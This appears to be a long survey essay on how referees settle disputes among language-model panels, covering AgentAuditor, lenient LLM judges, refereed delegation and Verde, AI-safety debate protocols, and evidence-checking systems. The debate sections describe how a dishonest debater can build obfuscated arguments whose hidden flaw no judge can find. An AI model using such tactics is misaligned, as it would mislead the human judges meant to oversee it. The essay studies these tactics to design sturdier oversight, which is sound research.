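Hiding how many models chose each answer is easy when the panel returns short answers, but harder when each model writes a page of reasoning, because three pages for one answer and one page for the other still show which side is larger. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentAuditor, a system that merges matching reasoning before a referee compares the answers.

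One of the paper's examples is a school problem about pizza. Kate's six friends will each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has 8, so they need 36 / 12 = 3 cheese pizzas and 24 / 8 = 3 pepperoni pizzas, six in all. Only one of three agents gets this right, and voting returns a wrong answer. The second agent combines the two kinds into ten slices per friend, although the pizzas have different numbers of slices. The third counts Kate as a seventh eater, which the problem does not say.

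AgentAuditor first splits each agent's reasoning into short steps, each ideally containing one calculation, fact or inference. It then builds a tree, starting with the first agent's steps as a single path. The program converts each later step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares it with the steps that already follow the current point in the tree. If the closest one is similar enough, the program merges the two and records that both agents took this step. Otherwise, it starts a new branch. The similarity threshold needs care because two steps can read almost alike but differ in one crucial number.

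In the pizza case, the tree has two forks that matter, one where the slices of different pizzas go into a single total and one where Kate joins the eaters. At each fork, the referee receives the shared steps that lead up to it and the next few steps of every branch, up to a fixed limit or the next fork. It compares the branches on correct facts and arithmetic, sound logic, attention to the problem's conditions, justified assumptions and concise reasoning. It then picks a branch, which the program follows to the next fork.

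A wrong choice early on could permanently rule out the right answer, so the program can keep several promising branches open. If these end in different answers, the referee compares them once more or solves the problem itself. Otherwise, the system falls back on the answer with the most support.

The majority remains partly visible after the merging because the referee's prompt shows how many agents support each branch and how their final answers divide. The prompt describes this information as a hint and instructs the referee to judge the quality of the reasoning rather than its popularity. Yang and colleagues rely on training to make the referee less dependent on the numbers.

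For this training, Yang and colleagues collected problems with known answers where at least one branch led to the right answer and another to a wrong one. At the fork, they labeled the branch leading to the right answer as preferred and a strong wrong branch as rejected. The examples include cases where the majority was right and cases where it was wrong. If the majority had always been wrong, the referee could have learned to pick the smaller side every time. They also varied the order of the branches so that the referee could not use position to identify the right answer.

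The training method is direct preference optimization. Let x be the input at a fork, w the preferred choice and l the rejected one. Let π be the probability the referee gives to a choice, and π₀ the probability it gave before training. For each example, the training minimizes

−log σ(β[log(π(w | x) / π₀(w | x)) − log(π(l | x) / π₀(l | x))])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the original model restrains the changes. The quantity falls when the referee raises its probability for the right branch relative to the wrong one. If the number of supporters says nothing about which branch is right, the referee can't lower it by counting them.

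### AgentAuditor's gains and costs

Yang and colleagues tested the system on panels of three agents that had exchanged answers for three rounds. All the models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The main comparison covers four ways of organizing the exchange and four sets of questions: school mathematics (GSM8K), two collections of competition mathematics (MATH and AMC), and a broad multiple-choice exam (MMLU). The plain judge in this comparison reads all the agents' reasoning and picks an answer.

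Averaged over the question sets, voting was right 56.0 to 56.7% of the time, depending on which of four arrangements the agents used to exchange answers. The plain judge scored 55.5 to 56.2%, below voting in three of the four. AgentAuditor scored 58.8 to 59.9%, about 3.2 points above voting.

The gain was smaller when the panel was stronger. On GSM8K, it was 3 to 4 points with Llama 3B models and 0.4 to 0.7 points with Qwen 7B models, which already scored above 92% by voting. It may be even smaller for current models on similar problems. Harder problems would leave more room for improvement, provided at least one model in the panel gives the right answer.

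AgentAuditor also processed fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than the plain judge. It used 973 per question, compared with 1,762 for the plain judge and 2,046 for a model that solved the problem again. It wrote more than the plain judge (105 tokens against 64) but read only about half as much, because it saw a few steps around each fork instead of the full reasoning. These figures exclude the panel's own answers and the training.

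### Does a plain judge follow the majority?

Yang and colleagues motivate their training by the concern that an ordinary model may prefer the larger side even when that side's reasoning is weaker. A judge that always sided with the majority would score 100% when the majority was correct and 0% when the minority was. On the AMC problems, the plain judge scored 83.3% when the majority was correct and 72.7% when the minority was. AgentAuditor scored 91.7% and 81.8%.

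So the plain judge didn't simply follow the majority on these problems, but the sample is tiny. The judge's 72.7% and AgentAuditor's 81.8% would fit 8 and 9 correct out of 11, a difference of one problem. On GSM8K, AgentAuditor was right in 65.4% of the minority-correct cases and 97.3% of the majority-correct cases. The paper's table and an earlier version of its text give different scores for the plain judge in GSM8K's minority-correct cases. The judge followed the majority almost every time according to the table, but not according to the text, so the comparison can't show whether the judge tends to follow the majority.

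Better evidence comes from larger tests on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts in a row, and TriviaQA, which asks general-knowledge questions. Three agents disagreed on about 60% of the MuSiQue questions and, judging by the published accuracies, 52% of the TriviaQA questions. On these contested questions, the plain judge rejected the vote's answer 49% of the time on MuSiQue and 46% on TriviaQA. Most of these rejections led to a wrong answer.

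When answers are free text, a departure can replace one wrong answer with another, so more than half of them can be wrong without making the panel less accurate. What counts is how many errors a referee corrects and how many right answers it spoils. Yang and colleagues' published rates imply the following numbers for every 100 contested questions:

| Questions | Referee | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net gain |
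|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Plain judge | 10.1 | 9.0 | +1.1 |
| MuSiQue | AgentAuditor, untrained | 8.6 | 4.4 | +4.2 |
| MuSiQue | AgentAuditor, trained | 12.8 | 5.5 | +7.3 |
| TriviaQA | Plain judge | 9.7 | 12.3 | −2.6 |
| TriviaQA | AgentAuditor, untrained | 6.7 | 4.7 | +2.0 |
| TriviaQA | AgentAuditor, trained | 8.7 | 2.0 | +6.7 |

On TriviaQA, the trained AgentAuditor rescued slightly fewer right answers than the plain judge, but it did better overall because it overruled far fewer right answers. The plain judge's main weakness on these questions was overruling right answers too often, which is close to the opposite of deferring to the majority. The untrained version also beat the plain judge on both sets, so part of the gain comes from comparing branches at the forks and part from training.

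Three-way splits weaken this evidence, because when all three agents give different answers, the vote still returns one of them but there is no majority to overrule. If the plain judge always followed a 2 to 1 majority and picked at random when all three answers differed, it would depart from the vote's answer in two thirds of the three-way splits. That would produce the observed rates if about 74% of the contested MuSiQue questions and 69% of the contested TriviaQA questions were three-way splits. Those shares are high, but possible with free-text answers. Separate results for 2 to 1 splits would settle the point.

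The two bodies of evidence are compatible. A stated or visible majority shifts judges' verdicts, sometimes by a large amount, but a plain judge that reads the panel's full reasoning doesn't generally appear to defer to the majority. Yang and colleagues' results don't show how much the supporter numbers in AgentAuditor's prompt still affect its decisions. When they shuffled the branches, the trained referee changed 12% of its decisions on MuSiQue and 6% on TriviaQA, but its accuracy moved by less than one point. Running the same experiment with the supporter numbers swapped would measure their remaining effect.

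### Judges that accept almost everything

A referee may also side with an accepting majority because it accepts most claims. Its verdict would stay the same if the tester hid the counts or swapped the labels, so the tester could mistake it for a referee that shares the panel's error. The tester can tell the two apart by also giving the referee the opposite claim, which in the hospital case is that the rate fell by less than 1.5 points, and checking whether it accepts both.

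AI judges can have a very strong tendency to accept what they review. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project page from the National University of Singapore, describes a study published as *Beyond Consensus* (2025). Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Overall, they accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%.

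Majority voting does little to correct a fault that nearly every judge has. If 14 independent judges each reject 25% of invalid items and 4% of valid ones, a majority of at least eight will reject an invalid item only about 1% of the time. If four rejections are enough, the panel catches about 48% of the invalid items and wrongly rejects about 0.2% of the valid ones. Real judges make overlapping mistakes, so the actual rates will differ, but the lower threshold still helps because judges reject invalid items more often than valid ones.

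The study used the judges' verdicts to estimate what share of a model's feedback was valid, then compared the estimates with marks from human annotators. The largest error was 17.6%. Majority voting reduced it to 14.8%, and a minority veto, which rejected anything that at least 4 of the 14 judges had rejected, reduced it to 2.8%. The veto also handled the 9.7% of verdicts that were missing or malformed better. A statistical correction for each judge's habits reduced the largest error to 1.2%, but it needed five sets of feedback marked by hand, which took about 200 hours.

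These errors are in estimates of a model's overall quality. Such an estimate can be accurate even if many individual verdicts are wrong, because wrongly rejecting a valid item offsets wrongly accepting an invalid one. The threshold of four is also specific to this panel and task, so a designer using other models would need labelled examples to find a suitable threshold.

The same rates do change how a 2 against 1 split should be read when deciding whether to accept a claim. The earlier calculation assumed that a model is equally reliable whichever way it votes. If a judge accepts 96% of valid claims and 75% of invalid ones, its acceptance is weak evidence, because it is only 1.28 times as likely to accept a valid claim as an invalid one. Its rejection is much stronger evidence, because it is 6.25 times as likely to reject an invalid claim as a valid one. With independent judges, two acceptances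 and one rejection multiply the odds that the claim is valid by 1.28 × 1.28 / 6.25, or about 0.26. This lowers the probability that the claim is valid from 50% to 21%, or from 90% to 70%.

If A, B and C had these tendencies in the hospital case, C's rejection would outweigh the two acceptances. A veto would then hold the claim back, but somebody would still have to check whether the 100 rows are duplicates.

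## Narrowing the dispute to a step the referee can check

A weak referee can reliably settle a dispute between much stronger parties if it can narrow the dispute to a step small enough for the referee to check. The clearest case comes from cloud computing, where a customer pays a company to run a program and can't check the result because the program is too large for the customer's own machine. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, proposed giving the same program to several companies. If their results differ, the customer acts as the referee and is guaranteed to find the right one as long as at least one company is honest. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), gave the method its name.

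### Twenty questions for a million steps

A program runs in steps, and each step changes the contents of the computer's memory, which make up the program's state. If two companies start from the same state and report different results, there must be a first step at which their states differ.

The referee finds this step by halving. It asks both companies for a fingerprint of their state at the midpoint. A fingerprint is a short string calculated from the data in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two different states with the same one. If the fingerprints match, the companies part somewhere in the second half. If they differ, the companies have already parted in the first half. The referee then halves the remaining stretch in the same way. If the program has a million steps and the companies part at step 637,214, the search begins like this:

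| Question | State after step | Fingerprints | Stretch still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | match | 500,000 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | differ | 500,000 to 750,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | match | 625,000 to 750,000 |
| 4 | 687,500 | differ | 625,000 to 687,500 |

Twenty halvings are enough to narrow a million steps to one, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A billion steps would take 30. Both companies agree on the state before the remaining step but disagree on the state after it. The referee runs that step itself, and any company whose final state doesn't match the referee's has made an error. The referee needs only the few pieces of memory that the step uses, and the companies can prove that these pieces belong to the state they both fingerprinted.

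Lying about the fingerprints doesn't help a dishonest company, because whatever it answers, its computation has to diverge from the honest company's at some step, and the search ends at such a step. Canetti and his co-authors also built Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, and ran it on commercial cloud servers.

The guarantee depends on four conditions. Both parties must start from the same state, or the search has no agreed starting point. They must accept the same rules for each step. Each step must be repeatable, so that two honest parties always get the same result. Finally, at least one party must be honest, which here means that it did the whole computation without even an innocent mistake.

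The last condition matters most for a panel of models, because the search proves one party wrong without proving the other right. If both are wrong in different ways, the referee rejects one wrong result and accepts the other. If both make the same error early on, their fingerprints match at that point, so the referee never checks that step and misses the error.

### Verde's version for machine learning

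*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to training and running neural networks. A customer could instead demand a cryptographic proof that the work was correct, but producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work. Proving a single training step takes about 15 minutes for a small network with 125 million parameters.

Verde first finds the training step at which two providers' results diverge, then the first operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication, on which they differ. The referee repeats only this operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

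The first phase splits the disputed stretch into many intervals instead of halving it. Each provider saves its state at, say, 20 points and sends the referee all 20 fingerprints at once, since they are short. The referee finds the interval where the fingerprints stop matching, and the providers rerun that interval and save 20 new states within it. In total, each provider repeats less than 6% of the training. With 100 saved states, it repeats only about 1% but has to store terabytes of data for a model with 8 billion parameters.

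Repeatability was the harder condition to meet. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of the additions can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷) + 1 gives 1, but 10¹⁷ + (−10¹⁷ + 1) gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding. Different graphics processors add in different orders, so two honest providers could disagree. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that fixes the order on all hardware. The library slowed training and running a Llama model with about a billion parameters by around 60%.

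This lets a referee settle whether a provider ran a model correctly, but not whether the model's answer is true. If the answer is false, two providers that run the model correctly will still agree on it.

### Which conditions fail in ordinary language

Suppose A and C each count the later patients in the hospital file, row by row. A reaches 800 and C reaches 700. By comparing their running totals, a referee would need at most ten questions to find the first row that A counted and C skipped. But repeating that step would not show who is right, because A counted every row and C left out the ones it considered duplicates. The referee would still have to decide whether that row is a duplicate.

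Disputes between language models are often hard to narrow to a single step that the referee can check. The models may read the question differently, so they don't share a starting point. They may take different routes to an answer, so their steps can't be compared one by one. A model may also write different reasoning when it gets the same question again. Even when the referee has found the disputed step, that step may be a specialist claim the referee can't check.

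AgentAuditor partly restores some of these conditions by merging matching steps, so that the referee compares the arguments where they branch. *Beyond Answer Voting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) matches individual claims instead, and hides the vote from the model that checks them.

### Checking conflicting claims without the vote

Liu and colleagues' method, DDRG, starts with three answers to the same question from one model, each with its reasoning, and takes the most common answer as the default. If all three differ, the first is the default.

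The model then turns each piece of reasoning into a graph. Each point in the graph is an exact quotation of a claim, and the links show which claims support which. The model pairs conflicting claims about the same thing from different graphs, such as two values for one quantity. Up to three of these pairs go to a verifier, a separate, larger model. The verifier first works out the disputed fact from the question, then compares both claims with its own result. It doesn't receive the vote or the list of final answers, although a quoted claim may contain one of the answers.

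A finding against a claim counts only if the default answer depends on that claim and the supported alternative points to a single different answer. When a finding counts, the first model gets the verifier's evidence and the remaining claims, and answers once more. The program adopts the new answer without another check. If there is no valid dispute, or no finding meets the conditions, the program returns the default answer.

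In one test problem, 30 bees leave a hive, 15 return, another 60 leave, and finally all the bees still outside come back. The three answers for how many come back at the end were 90, 15 and 75, so the default was 90. That answer added 30 and 60 but ignored the 15 that had already returned. The verifier worked out the number still outside and rejected the claim behind the 90, and the new answer was 75, which is correct.

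Liu and colleagues tested the method on 4,868 questions in medicine, mathematics and logic. Averaged over five question sets, it raised accuracy from 72.09% to 72.74% with Qwen2.5 7B and from 66.17% to 66.58% with Llama 3.1 8B. These averages include all the unanimous cases, which the method leaves alone. The gains are larger on the splits:

| Model | Split | Questions | Vote | DDRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
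| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 to 1 | 1,258 | 51.3% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | three different answers | 190 | 30.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 to 1 | 1,787 | 54.3% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | three different answers | 404 | 28.7% | 32.7% |

The method rarely intervenes. With Qwen, it corrected 63 wrong answers and spoiled 29 right ones, and with Llama it corrected 38 and spoiled 7. To improve on a vote, a referee must correct more answers than it spoils, and the method did so with both models. But it missed most of the errors it could have corrected. Qwen's default was wrong in 442 cases where one of the other answers was right, and the method corrected 60 of them. With Llama, it corrected 34 of 651.

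It is also unclear how much matching claims contributes. On a subset of 160 questions, the vote got 116 right and the full method 118. A version without the graphs got 117, and one that kept the graphs but dropped the requirement that the default depend on the rejected claim got 119. These differences are too small to show that either part helps. Since the verifier is larger than the models whose answers it checks, some of the gain may come from its greater knowledge.

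The verifier can also be wrong about the narrow question, so narrowing helps only if a referee can judge the small question more reliably than the large one. On one logic problem, two of the three answers were correct, but the verifier missed a contradiction in the minority's reasoning, and the program replaced the correct answer with a wrong one. An exact quotation shows where a claim came from, but the claim may still be false.

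### How little a judge would have to read

A referee would have very little to check if it could count on the opposing side to point out the error. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how little. They study debates in which two parties argue for opposite answers before a judge. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) the judge must inspect, across the input and everything the debaters write, to be sure of the right verdict.

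Their main technique has one debater write out the result of every elementary logical operation in a computation. The other debater then accepts the computation or points to one operation as wrong. If there are s operations, the judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which one it is. It then reads three more, for the operation's claimed output and its two inputs, and checks whether they fit. The total is

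log₂ s + 3

or about 23 bits for a million operations and 33 for a billion. The judge reads about as many bits as the cloud customer asks questions, for the same reason: each bit halves the number of places where the error could be. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, no method can get below log₂ n, which is about 20 for a million bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the judge's share stays this small, growing only with the logarithm of the input's length, for every problem that debate can decide efficiently. But the debaters may have to write enormously more than the judge reads. The theorem also assumes they have unlimited computing power, so the one who is right can always find the faulty operation. The paper leaves open whether debates between real language models need so little reading.

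### When neither side can find the flaw

The assumption of unlimited power had already caused problems in experiments with people. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reports on debates about physics questions between human debaters before human judges. A dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that nobody could easily find, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem.

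Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Standard tests quickly show that it isn't prime, without revealing its factors. Suppose the dishonest side picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, so it must be prime. The honest side knows one of these statements is false but can't tell which, because knowing would amount to being able to factor RSA-2048.

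In the cloud dispute, the honest company could always answer the referee's question about the midpoint, because it had run every step. Here, neither side has searched the numbers below X, so the honest side can't answer even the first question. The referee can keep splitting the range, but almost every small part it checks will contain no factor, as the dishonest side claimed.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn that factoring is hard and testing for primes is easy. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It argues from this claim to its answer, then defends the claim the same way. After many rounds, it has either reached a true claim or collected enough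 plausible false ones to support almost anything.

Honest arguments can look much like obfuscated ones. In two of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped, less than half of the argument contained about 30 claims, and the judge often needed at least 99% confidence in a single claim to side with the honest debater. The dishonest debater can say that an honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere, just as the honest debater says about an obfuscated one. If one step of a 1,000-step argument is wrong and nobody knows which, a referee that checks 50 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it.

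Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search, or robust enough that only many errors would make it fail. They also note that experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something they could not prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time. A referee that accepts only what it can follow would reject many of those correct answers.

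### Making the other side find the error

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond with a debate between two models, a prover and an estimator. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims. The estimator no longer has to find the flaw and only states how likely each smaller claim is to be true. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a human can judge.

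At that point, the prover's reward depends on the size of the estimator's error and on whether the prover named its direction correctly. For example, suppose the estimator gives the last claim a 90% chance and the prover calls this too low. The prover gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. If claims like this one are true 90% of the time, its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. To gain on average, the prover needs information that the estimate doesn't reflect. Earlier rounds work similarly, except that the reward depends on whether the estimates at one level fit those at the next.

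An obfuscated argument might have ten parts, one of them false, with neither side knowing which. The estimator can give each part a 10% chance of being false. The prover can't do better than pick a part at random, so it earns very little. It can't show that any estimate is wrong, so it fails to establish its claim.

An honest prover can still win, because an estimator that denies a true claim must eventually contradict itself or the human judge. The rewards grow from round to round, so the gain at that point outweighs whatever the prover lost earlier. However, this works only under several assumptions:

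- The argument is stable, which means that small errors in the estimates can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If no smaller claim has more than a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed, preferably small number.
- The prover knows the right answer to every smaller claim it uses.
- The estimator has abilities comparable to the prover's, and somewhat more computing time.
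- The human judgment at the end is correct.

Stability is the most restrictive condition. Suppose an argument needs all 1,000 of its steps to hold, and they do. A dishonest estimator can say that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be false. Its estimate for every step is off by only 0.1 percentage points, yet the estimator denies the conclusion completely. The prover can't win much by attacking any single estimate. The method can't distinguish correct arguments of this kind from obfuscated ones, so it rejects both.

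Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that honest estimators do about as well as their opponents on average over many questions, but they don't prove this for each question. The bound on the estimator's work also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts the prover may use at each level. This factor is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this. The results are mathematical and don't include tests with language models.

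### How fragile an argument may be

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer, simpler method for the same class of arguments, and its guarantee holds for each individual question. The first debater breaks a claim into parts and says which are true. If the second debater shows that the argument is too fragile, the first loses at once. Otherwise, the second debater draws one part at random, and they repeat the process with that part until they reach one that a human can judge.

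Li and colleagues measure fragility by giving each part a weight, so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Their measure, ρ, is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. If the second debater picks a part at random, in proportion to the weights that give this smallest sum, it picks a false one with a probability of at least 1/ρ whenever the conclusion is false.

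Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it. If the first debater says that 66 do, at least 17 of those must be wrong for the claim to fail. Each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is about 3.9 and a random draw finds an error about a quarter of the time. But if the debater says that only 50 support the claim, a single error overturns it, so each paper has a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. Arguments in which every step must hold are the most fragile, because ρ equals the number of steps.

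With d levels, one run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For two levels and ρ = 4, that is 1 in 16, so 47 runs would catch it about 95% of the time. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can work with substantially fewer human judgments for the same argument unless it makes use of how people reach them.

The second debater only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on its parts, not which parts are false, and a referee from outside the field may well be able to understand that too. In the hospital case, the two sides disagree about 100 rows. The claim that the rate fell by at least 1.5 points is true only if at most 34 of them are duplicates. If the claim is false, a row drawn at random has at least a 35% chance of being a duplicate, and ten different rows would include one about 99% of the time. A single duplicate would prove A and B wrong about the file,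 but the referee would still need to know how many there are to decide the claim.

If the claim had been that the rate fell by at least 2 points, one duplicate among the 100 rows would make it false, and a check of ten rows would find the duplicate only 10% of the time.

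## Deciding on cited evidence instead of the models' word

A referee that has only its own knowledge of the field may be unable to verify even a small claim, but it can ask both sides for a source. In evidence-anchored adjudication, the referee decides a dispute by whether cited source material supports each claim. For example, a reader who knows nothing about hospital statistics can still open a report at page 12 and see whether a figure is there. The referee no longer has to take a panel member's word, but it still has to read the source and judge what it establishes.

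### From a quotation to a verdict

Each side first splits its answer into claims and attaches an exact quotation to every claim, with its location. The referee, or a program it uses, then confirms that the quotation appears at that location. The referee then judges whether the passage supports the claim and records the claim as supported, contradicted or unsettled.

Checking that a quotation exists needs no language model. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that keeps a quotation only if it appears in the cited passage as one unbroken stretch of at least two words and eight characters. The program ignores differences in spacing and in the style of dashes and quotation marks. It catches invented quotations, but it can't determine whether a real one is relevant to the claim.

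A model makes that judgment, and it may simply accept what a side says the quotation shows. Pavlíček and colleagues therefore don't tell the model that audits the quotations which role proposed them or what that role said they show. The auditor decides whether the quoted text shows the claim to be true, false or neither. A program accepts the finding only if the auditor's reading matches the proposer's.

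A passage can also support only a slightly weaker claim than the one at issue. For example, "readmissions fell among patients over 65" does not establish that readmissions fell overall. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) suggests that people and models often disagree about such cases. Its author and a model judge separately labelled 30 parts of answers. They agreed on 20 when the judge was Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 22 when it was Claude Sonnet 5.5. In most disagreements, only the author thought that the answer added something its source did not support. The sample is small, and only one person labelled it.

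A claim can be "unsettled" because nobody found a relevant passage or because the passages contradict each other. Some systems then search for more evidence. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a medical question-answering referee that compares three answers, one from a model's memory, one from a curated collection and one from a fresh search. The referee can adopt one answer, accept a conclusion that at least two share if the evidence doesn't contradict it, or report that it needs another search.

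### EviSearch: reading the paper before the answers

Medical researchers who compare clinical trials first copy the results of each published trial into a table. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) automates this for trials in one type of advanced prostate cancer. Its table has 133 columns on topics such as trial design, patients, outcomes and side effects.

Two agents, models with tools and a task, fill in every column separately. One receives the whole paper, including images of its pages, while the other starts with none of it and searches the text. Both run on Qwen3.6-27B, but they read the paper differently, so their errors only partly overlap.

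A third agent acts as the referee. It first fills in the columns without seeing the other two agents' answers. It receives their values, reasoning and citations only after it has submitted its own values. Ahuja and colleagues enforce this order through the tools the agent has at each stage, because telling a model to ignore answers it can see may not work. Where the candidates differ, the referee reads the cited pages and chooses a final value. It also grades all three candidates, including its own.

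A separate verifier then reads the page cited for each value. It must answer the column's question from the page before comparing its answer with the candidate value, because a number on the page may answer a different question, such as a survival time that belongs to the other treatment group. If the verifier reaches a different answer or finds none, the system keeps the value, marks it as uncorroborated and sends it to a human reviewer.

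Ahuja and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that admitted a value only if the verifier could reproduce it. The verifier sometimes overlooked what was on the page, so 53% of the values its objections removed were correct. Under the more lenient rule, its objections led the system to correct 0.38% of all cells and introduce errors into 0.34%, so they barely changed the table's accuracy.

The accuracy figures below come from Claude Opus 5, which compared each value with one that clinicians had recorded and gave partial credit for incomplete answers:

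| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same model, one reading of the text | 89.0% |
| Agent with the whole paper | 89.7% |
| Agent that searches the paper | 92.3% |
| EviSearch with its referee | 91.7% |
| Perfect choice between the two agents | 93.2% |

The full system was slightly less accurate than the searching agent alone. Even a perfect choice between the two agents would have added only 0.9 points to the better agent's accuracy. Ahuja and colleagues did not run the system with only the referee removed, so these comparisons are the closest available measure of what the referee contributes.

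Disagreement was more useful for directing human review. Cells that were uncorroborated or on which the two agents disagreed made up 15.6% of the table but contained about 40% of its errors. A reviewer who corrected every error in those cells would raise accuracy to 95.2%. Reviewing the same share of the searching agent's cells at random would raise that agent's accuracy to 93.5%.

Most of the errors were in cells where the agents had not disagreed, so a tiebreaker would not be used on them. The published figures imply that the system lost about 8.3 points of accuracy, of which about 3.5 were in the review queue, 2.8 in cells that both agents had left blank, and 2.0 in cells where both agents had given the same value and the verifier had confirmed it.

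### VeriHarness: checking agreed claims too

*VERIHARNESS* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) checks agreed claims as well as disputed ones in long tasks such as legal memos, financial models and computer code. One model attempts a task ten times, then checks the attempts against the source files. It can open documents, trace a number to its origin and repeat a calculation.

One of their examples asks for a company's 2025 revenue. Two attempts cite a draft report and give 100 million dollars, and a third cites the final report and gives 120 million dollars. The system then runs two investigations in separate conversations with the model, so neither has access to the other's notes. The first examines the points on which the attempts differ and finds in the version history that the final report replaced the draft, so 120 million is right. The second looks for mistakes that all the attempts share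 and finds in the file's metadata that the currency is euros. The correct answer is therefore 120 million euros, but a vote would have returned 100 million dollars, and a referee that considered only the disagreement would have returned 120 million dollars.

A model with a fresh context then receives the records of both investigations, but not the conversations behind them. It can uphold a finding, overturn it or leave it open. It selects the attempt with the fewest documented defects, lists the corrections needed and notes which claims remain unsettled. The system applies the corrections and delivers the result with the record of its checks.

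Zhang and colleagues also measured how often agreement was misleading, using 1,692 claims from Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at tasks in banking, law and consulting. All ten attempts agreed on the value for 917 claims, and 34% of those values were wrong. For the other 775 claims, at least one attempt was right 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time.

They tested the system on five sets of tasks, with either Gemini 3.5 Flash or Claude Opus 4.8 both doing the work and checking it. The average scores were as follows:

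| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Ordinary checker with the same files, then corrections | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| Disputed claims only | 51.5 | 54.3 |
| Agreed claims only | 50.0 | 52.6 |
| Both investigations in one context | 52.6 | 55.3 |
| Both, without the written checking advice | 51.3 | 53.8 |
| Full system | 53.4 | 56.1 |

Selecting an attempt by majority vote scored 47.5 with Gemini and 50.4 with Claude. When the system could select an attempt but not correct it, it scored 51.6 and 53.7. Picking the best attempt every time would have scored about 63 with either model.

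Each investigation helped on its own, and the two together helped more. Putting both in one context lowered the score by 0.8 points with either model. But every version of the system kept the final context, where the findings are judged, so the experiment doesn't show how much that step adds.

*CLAIR-Fin* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) tests a final evidence check more directly. Its system drafts answers to questions about a central bank's annual report, then a model checks whether the cited evidence supports each sentence. Removing this check lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 59.2% to 56.1%, or by about 15 questions out of 500.

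When Claude searched for shared mistakes on the banking, law and consulting tasks, it never rejected a claim that all ten attempts had right, but it upheld some that all ten had wrong. In about 70% of these wrongly upheld cases, it had checked a correct intermediate result, and the mistake came at a later step.

### Three hundred claims with the same evidence

EviSearch and VeriHarness both search for evidence and judge it, so a wrong verdict may come from either the search or the judging. Pavlíček and colleagues tested judging alone by giving every method the same passages and no means of searching for more. They used 300 claims that human fact-checkers had labelled: 105 supported, 105 refuted, 45 with too little evidence and 45 with conflicting evidence. Each claim usually came with eight short passages, some from the fact-checkers' notes on that claim and others from notes on different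 claims about related topics.

A single judge read the passages and chose one of the four labels. In the alternative, a tribunal, one model quoted evidence for the strongest case it could find, a second looked for counter-evidence and missing qualifications, and the auditor judged the quotations. A program then applied a fixed rule to the findings the auditor accepted. If they all pointed one way, it returned that verdict, and if they pointed both ways, it returned "conflicting". If the auditor accepted nothing, the tribunal abstained, which counted as the label for too little evidence.

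The models came from the Qwen 3.5 family, in sizes of 9 and 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A definite verdict in this table is any label other than too little evidence:

| Method | Correct, of 300 | Definite verdicts | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B judge | 186 | 203 | 153 | 50 |
| 9B judge, majority of five readings | 196 | 212 | 163 | 49 |
| 9B tribunal | 164 | 166 | 130 | 36 |
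| 27B judge | 156 | 146 | 118 | 28 |

The tribunal scored below the judge because it decided less often. When it reached a verdict, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the judge. It abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the judge had labelled correctly. Only 34 of the abstentions matched the fact-checkers' label, and the other 98 counted as errors, the same as wrong verdicts. Someone who minds a wrong verdict more than a missing one might still prefer the tribunal, which gave 36 wrong verdicts to the judge's 50.

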